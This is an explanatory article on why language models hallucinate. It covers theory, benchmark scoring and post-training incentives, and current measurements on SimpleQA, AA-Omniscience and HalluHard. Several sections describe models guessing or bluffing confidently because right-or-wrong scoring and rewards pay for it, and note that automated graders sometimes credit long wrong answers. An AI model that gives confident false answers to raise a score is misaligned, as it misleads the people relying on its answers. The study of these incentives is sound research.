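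Training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so the proof of Theorem 3 treats the correct answer to an unseen question as if it were picked after training. The classifier from Theorem 1 can then do no better than chance on that question, which means it is wrong half the time on average. Theorem 1 multiplies this rate by 2, so the model's error rate is roughly the share of answered questions that it never saw answered in training, which the singleton rate estimates.

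Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that comes close to this floor. It memorizes every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%. So adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A model that imitates the text will give a definite date as often as people do, even when it lacks the date.

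Capital cities are different because every capital appears many times in the training text. Their singleton rate is close to zero, which puts the lower bound below zero. A bound below zero gives no reason to expect errors, though it doesn't rule them out. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Real facts are seldom as arbitrary as the theorem assumes. Kalai and Vempala note that a model could learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day and so guess their lunches better than chance. But the theorem also makes the model's task easier by assuming that the training data contain no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations where these conditions fail.

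### Errors that come from a poor model

Some falsehoods concern facts that are easy to work out or that appear often in the training data. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, missing facts can't explain the difference.

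Older models show the same problem in a simpler form. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. For the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it gives each ending the same probability in both cases. If it picks "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time for "she" and 70% of the time for "he". The average error rate across the two prompts is 50% whatever the probabilities, and more training text would not lower it.

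Invented references probably belong here too. Authors publicize their papers, so a typical title appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, yet language models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles. If so, looking titles up in a database would help, even if the database were built entirely from the training data.

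*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) shows the effect of limited capacity in a network with 15,145 parameters trained to tell facts from non-facts. The network gave some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Giving facts more weight in training sharpened the network's confidence in them, but more non-facts also received high confidence. Because the network has too little memory to avoid both misses and false positives, reducing one increases the other.

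### Testing the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it and take so little computing power that thousands can be trained. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false rows in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a slope of about a half is compatible with the theory.

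They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. They varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8% and kept the total amount of training the same. Models trained with fewer singletons hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately.

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some of the training examples. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, so greater miscalibration does not guarantee fewer errors, even though it lowers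 the theoretical minimum hallucination rate. Repeating examples early in training reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucination by 8–10%.

The 40% figure also needs careful interpretation because it measures text the model generates without being asked a question. A model that recites a few well-learned biographies more often will have a lower hallucination rate, but it won't be any better at giving someone else's birthday. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition could bias a model towards the repeated facts.

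*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with larger models. The researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements and properties. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of singletons, examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all. They counted a correct formula as a "discovery" if it was absent from the training data. On unseen materials from the same version of the database, gpt-oss-20b produced both more discoveries and more hallucinations as the share of singletons rose.

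On materials added to the database later, discoveries rose but hallucinations fell. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of materials it got right within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% with no singletons in the training data to 27.8% with only singletons. Almost all of its output on these materials (98–99%) was already absent from the training data, so the number of new formulas could hardly rise, and correct ones replaced wrong ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Their singletons were also combinations of elements, not individual facts, so this is a looser test than the one with biographies.

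The link between singletons and discoveries also depended on calibration. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the share of singletons, and a larger share no longer led to more discoveries.

### Does saying something new require errors?

If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and true statements are rare, as Kalai and Vempala assume, then almost every new statement a model outputs is false. *Innovation* (2026) turns this into a bound. If at most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, then on average at least a fraction $1 - K/|U|$ of the model's new statements are hallucinations. With 1,000 true statements among 365,000 unseen ones, this fraction is 99.7%.

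Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely, because scientific data make some more plausible than others. Suppose each plausible candidate has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true. A model that generates such candidates would then produce, on average, between one and nine hallucinations for every discovery. Training data with fewer singletons may reduce hallucination, but may also reduce discovery.

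Computer scientists have studied a similar trade-off without probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent picks a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and after each one an algorithm must produce a new string. The algorithm wins if it eventually stops making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always win, even when it can't identify the language.

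An algorithm may have to be very cautious to win. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, the language is the even numbers, and the opponent has revealed 8, 16 and 24. An algorithm that sticks to multiples of 8 makes no errors but leaves out three-quarters of the even numbers. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm similarly moves to more and more restrictive candidates. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse".

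*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that for many lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can avoid both hallucination and mode collapse. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), concludes that the tension between avoiding hallucination and avoiding mode collapse is inherent under every formal definition of breadth in that earlier work.

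These results depend on how much breadth the algorithm must have. According to *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), an algorithm can be valid and fairly broad if it only has to cover some positive fraction of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes validity instead, letting the algorithm keep making errors at a fixed rate. For every such rate, there is a list of languages that an algorithm can handle with that error rate but not with any lower one.

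The game differs greatly from a real chatbot. The algorithm has unlimited time and computing power, and it receives only valid examples and no corrections. The guarantee must hold against the worst possible opponent, but it only requires outputs to become valid eventually, with no limit on the number of errors before then. The results show that avoiding errors can reduce the variety of outputs, but they don't predict how often a real model will hallucinate.

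### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the strongest claim, that every language model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. The paper defines a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth function", which assigns the correct output to every input. Both must be computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate their outputs. The paper argues that hallucination is inevitable because no model can learn every computable function.

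Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. They number all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument is sound, but it chooses the correct answers to make the models fail, and it doesn't show that they fail on questions anyone would ask. It also gives no error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that the errors are inevitable but argues that they can still be vanishingly rare. The two claims are compatible because even an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of coming up.

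In the OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. By Theorem 1, such a system must be poorly calibrated as a model of text, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining. Their disagreement with Xu and colleagues is largely about definitions. If a hallucination is any departure from the correct output, "I don't know" counts as one whenever the question has an answer.

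The more often a system abstains, the fewer questions it answers, and a system that abstains on every question is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer if it must never answer falsely. For some yes-or-no problems, no program can separate all the "yes" cases from all the "no" cases, so a program that always responds and never errs must abstain on some cases that do have an answer. Birthdays are a much easier case, because if the date is missing from the training data and nothing else hints at it, a model that abstains gives up only a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

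## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, even though a 1-in-365 guess is useless to someone who wants to know the birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because developers use tests of this kind to compare and select models.

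The proof covers any question with a finite list of possible answers. One answer on the list must earn the point, so at least one has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer has a higher average score than abstaining, however small the chance.

### When a wrong answer costs points

Guessing is no longer free if the test deducts points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns, on average,

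$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

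The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Some human exams have long penalized errors or given credit for blank answers. The OpenAI preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among them. Students can read the rule in the instructions and decide when to guess.

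### What popular benchmarks reward

Most prominent tests for language models, known as benchmarks, have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine scored responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

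The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade other models' responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a response that contains hallucinations. Automated graders also encourage bluffing, because they sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct.

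Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. For example, a test for social bias includes questions whose correct answer is that readers can't tell from the text who committed a crime. Kalai and colleagues also cite a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. This score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

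The scoring method can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini is therefore 4.6 percentage points more accurate. But if a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and no answer earns zero, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

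### A safeguard that lowers the score

Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adding a simple safeguard against hallucination. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. If not, it returned "I don't know".

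The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1. The second figure is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting it from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro this was 71 − 43 = 28% without the safeguard and 61 − 52 = 9% with it. The same calculation works for the other three models, to within about a point because of rounding:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
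|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the safeguard, every model gave fewer correct answers but far fewer wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The threshold is even lower for the other three models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see a ten-point loss and might leave the safeguard out.

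### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes its scoring rule. They added a sentence to every SimpleQA question saying how much credit "I don't know" would earn, in amounts equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With this rubric, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%, and the other models gained one or two percentage points.

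The gains in accuracy came from a different safeguard, in which the system chose the better of the two answers instead of returning "I don't know" when the stated rule gave no points for abstaining. A developer could do the same on an ordinary benchmark that is known to score only accuracy. The advantage of the open rubric is that the same system can guess on one question and abstain on another, depending on the rule it receives. The experiment involved no training, so it shows which kind of test would favour the safeguard, but not whether models developed under such tests would hallucinate less.

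The rule also changed the results without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the instructions asked for a best guess. The same instructions cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini left unanswered from 63.2% to 1.5% and raised its accuracy to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so declining had mostly prevented errors.

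The models did not adjust enough when the penalty for errors rose. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that output "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models were therefore overconfident even when the question included the penalty for an error.

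### Fine-tuning on new facts

Benchmark scoring can influence a model only through developers' decisions, but post-training changes the model directly. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller set of example questions and answers. If the model can't already answer a question, the example trains it to output a specific fact it did not have.

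*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this encourages hallucination. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

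The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and had become worse at answering questions about other facts. In a linear fit, test accuracy fell by 0.83 points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by 0.73 points for each tenth made up of known ones.

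Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it already knew. On questions that the original model consistently got right, a version trained only on unknown facts was 95.6% accurate if training stopped early and 55.8% accurate after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues used these wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination. Their test gave no credit for abstaining, so it measures lost recall more than a tendency to guess.

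*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses to unknown facts in its training data. If those responses were all definite answers, the model will tend to give a definite answer too.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards guessing

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the same scoring that rewards guessing on benchmarks.

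Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of reinforcement finetuning on four small open models trained on about 40,000 competition problems. They tested the models on problems with no answer, many of which they made by deleting a necessary fact. One problem was to find which number someone had erased from a list of consecutive integers, with no information about where the list began. After standard training, a model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

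The models refused few of these problems before training and even fewer afterward. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, even though its instructions were to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The other models showed similar drops.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although the added training problems were all mathematical. Its accuracy on answerable school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. But the smallest model still refused only 1% of the deliberately altered competition problems.

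This training teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but it still rewards guessing on answerable ones. Suppose a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model has probability $q$ of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing then earns $u$ on average, and answering earns $(1-u)q$. When the question clearly has an answer, $u$ is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right earns more on average than refusing.

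### Training that rewards abstention

Penalizing errors fixes this, and researchers have started to build the rule for when to answer into the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models.

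Any fixed reward sets a single confidence threshold for answering. TruthRL, for example, uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so the trained model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses. An earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds, each stated in the prompt, failed because the model hallucinated about equally often at every threshold.

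He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of this failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the wrong answers get a training signal of −1 and the abstentions +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation 4.5, but the signals are still −1 and +1, because the division cancels out the penalty's size. The size has some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

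He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually shrank all the rewards for demanding targets by a common factor, which leaves the answering rule unchanged. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

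The model thus learned to respond to the target, but it was still overconfident at the highest setting, where 81% of its answers were correct instead of at least 90%. He and colleagues compare their method with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence. RLCR needs a separate rule to turn that confidence into a decision to answer or abstain, whereas their model makes the decision itself.

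### Objections to the incentive argument

Benchmark scores are not the training reward, and OpenAI accepts in its blog post on the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still shape the final model because developers use them to choose data, model designs and training methods. They don't document a case in which a developer rejected a safeguard because it lowered accuracy by a point, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The experiments by Shi and colleagues are stronger evidence for an incentive to guess, because the right-or-wrong score was itself the reward. The results of Gekhman and colleagues point to a cause that changes in scoring would not remove.

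OpenAI argues that greater capability alone would not stop models from hallucinating, because some questions have no available answer. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

A more practical difficulty is that people rarely tell a chatbot how certain it needs to be. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that ordinary benchmarks resemble real use more closely. They suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model judges the seriousness of an error for itself, though they would need an agreed scale of harms. A company could also state a threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions. That would suit a pharmacy's chatbot better than a general assistant, which handles both trivia and medical questions.

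Estimating uncertainty can be expensive. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment requires two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary chatbot needs only one answer, and the whole experiment cost $2,778.56. OpenAI replies that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language. As OpenAI notes, a model with some knowledge of Māori has to work out how likely its answer is to be right, which is harder, and most real questions are closer to that case. The method of He and colleagues moves much of the computation into training, after which a single response is enough.

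People may also prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". If so, post-training on human ratings would keep rewarding guesses even if every benchmark penalized them. Kalai and colleagues do not test what users prefer. The closest evidence in their paper is the WildBench scale, which can rank an unhelpful response below one with hallucinations, but that is a grading instruction, not a measure of users' choices. Users comparing two answers may not know which is false, so their ratings can favour an error they would have penalized after checking it.

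## How is hallucination measured, and how common is it now?

A language model's hallucination rate depends on the test. On LongFact, which consists of questions that call for long answers on well-documented topics, the lowest rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family are around 1%, according to Fan and colleagues. On their own test, HalluHard, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%. The models could not search the web in either case. HalluHard's questions cover more obscure matters, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true.

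### Three kinds of test

Short questions with a single, indisputable answer are the easiest to grade. The best-known set is OpenAI's SimpleQA. A grading model compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA is now too easy for models that can search the web. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 95.1% with search, and an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's entries contain errors, so scores can barely rise further.

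Other tests supply a document and ask for a summary of it, or for an answer based on it alone. The grader checks whether the document supports each statement in the output. Gaps in the model's training data matter much less because the document contains all the information the model needs. Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model told to use only the document will fail if it adds a true fact from memory.

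Long answers to open questions can't be checked against a stored answer, so graders split them into single claims and look for evidence on each one. LongFact does this with a program called SAFE. For each claim, SAFE generates a search query, uses the results to generate the next query, and after five searches rates whether the results support the claim. It receives only the snippets that the search engine displays, not the full pages, so it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table deep inside a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

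The hallucination rate also depends on whether it counts false claims or answers that contain at least one. If 2% of a model's claims are false and each answer contains 20 independent claims, the rate is 2% per claim but about 33% per answer.

### Short questions with a penalty for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short questions written for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities. It rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions, and Jackson and colleagues used trial runs on leading models to keep the set difficult. The models being tested have no search tool and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

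One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

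The net score uses the familiar rule, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, in first place with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, 12%. The other columns below follow from the published figures in the same way, to within a few points because of rounding.

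| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| A program that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Per hundred questions, that is 12 of 21 (57%) for Fable 5.2 and 31 of 64 (48%) for Claude 4.1 Opus. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine questions it now leaves unanswered or half answered, its rate would rise to 75% (12 of 16) with no more wrong answers. A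 very knowledgeable model misses only a few of the hardest questions, so it can have a high rate while rarely being wrong. About 13% of the full answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong.

The real progress over the year is the fall in wrong answers among the leading models, from 31% to 12%. These figures probably understate the improvement, because version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and across 86 models the average net score on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

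Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google had not yet released the model in mid-November, and that its rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The top three net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, so Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%. Carbon therefore gives one or two wrong answers per hundred questions, but fails to give a full answer to at least a third of them.

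Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 is the better choice. Carbon becomes better once the harm reaches somewhere between one and four times the good, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. A low rate on its own is weak evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

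None of these figures measures the error rate on everyday questions, most of which are much easier. The instructions also give models more encouragement to abstain than an ordinary chat does, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than in these tests.

### Checking each claim in a conversation

HalluHard comes closer to how people use chatbots. Each of its 950 opening questions starts a three-turn conversation, and a second language model generates the two follow-up questions from the exchange so far. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines, and the legal ones mostly from an existing set that includes bar exam questions.

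For law, research and medicine, an automated judge then works through four steps:

1. It extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the source.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times for each claim, and stops when the evidence is sufficient. It can open web pages and PDFs in full.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own search tool takes over.

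To limit costs, the researchers judged five claims from each response in 100 conversations from each of these three fields. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and judged whole responses, so a response with even one invented function counts as a hallucination.

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand in about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. Its disagreement with the students on about one content decision in eight is large for a test whose best result is about 30%. The check also covered only ten responses, all on research questions.

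Fan and colleagues reported these hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025:

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
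| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most in research and medicine. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search. These models are a year old, and hallucination rates were already falling from one generation to the next. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, without search, averaged 64.8%, 11 points more than GPT-5.2.

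More reasoning did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell again to 25.7% at the highest. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more claims and sources, which gives the model more chances to be wrong.

Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer also reappeared in later answers, since the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation instead, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

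In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones, possibly because an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to make an answer seem likely but not enough to make it correct. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

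### Why search does not remove errors about what a source says

Searching the web is a good way to check that a paper exists, because its title appears on many pages, but checking what it says usually requires the full text. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references on the research questions that were faulty fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of the model's claims that the source failed to support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, that share stayed above 50% even with search.

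The models in the test could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model could cite a real paper after seeing little more than its title and a snippet, then fill in the details with plausible text. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains why search helped Claude more. Better tools for reading PDFs should remove some of these errors.

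Access to the text isn't enough, though, because the model still has to report it accurately. Google's FACTS benchmark tests this separately, by checking answers against a document that the model has received. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for models from late 2025:

| Model | Answers based on a supplied document | Short questions from memory | Questions with web search |
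|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The three models differed far more in what they could answer from memory than in how well they used a document. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge gave it no advantage over GPT-5 once both had the source. Subtracting a score from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because Claude Opus 4.5, for example, often declines short questions, which lowers its accuracy without adding false statements. The columns also use different questions, so the gap between the last two only roughly indicates the benefit of search.

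Newer tests apply the same check to longer pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Graders compare each finished document with the source files for the task. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is harsher than counting claims, but it suits legal work, where one invented fact can spoil an otherwise good brief.

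### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

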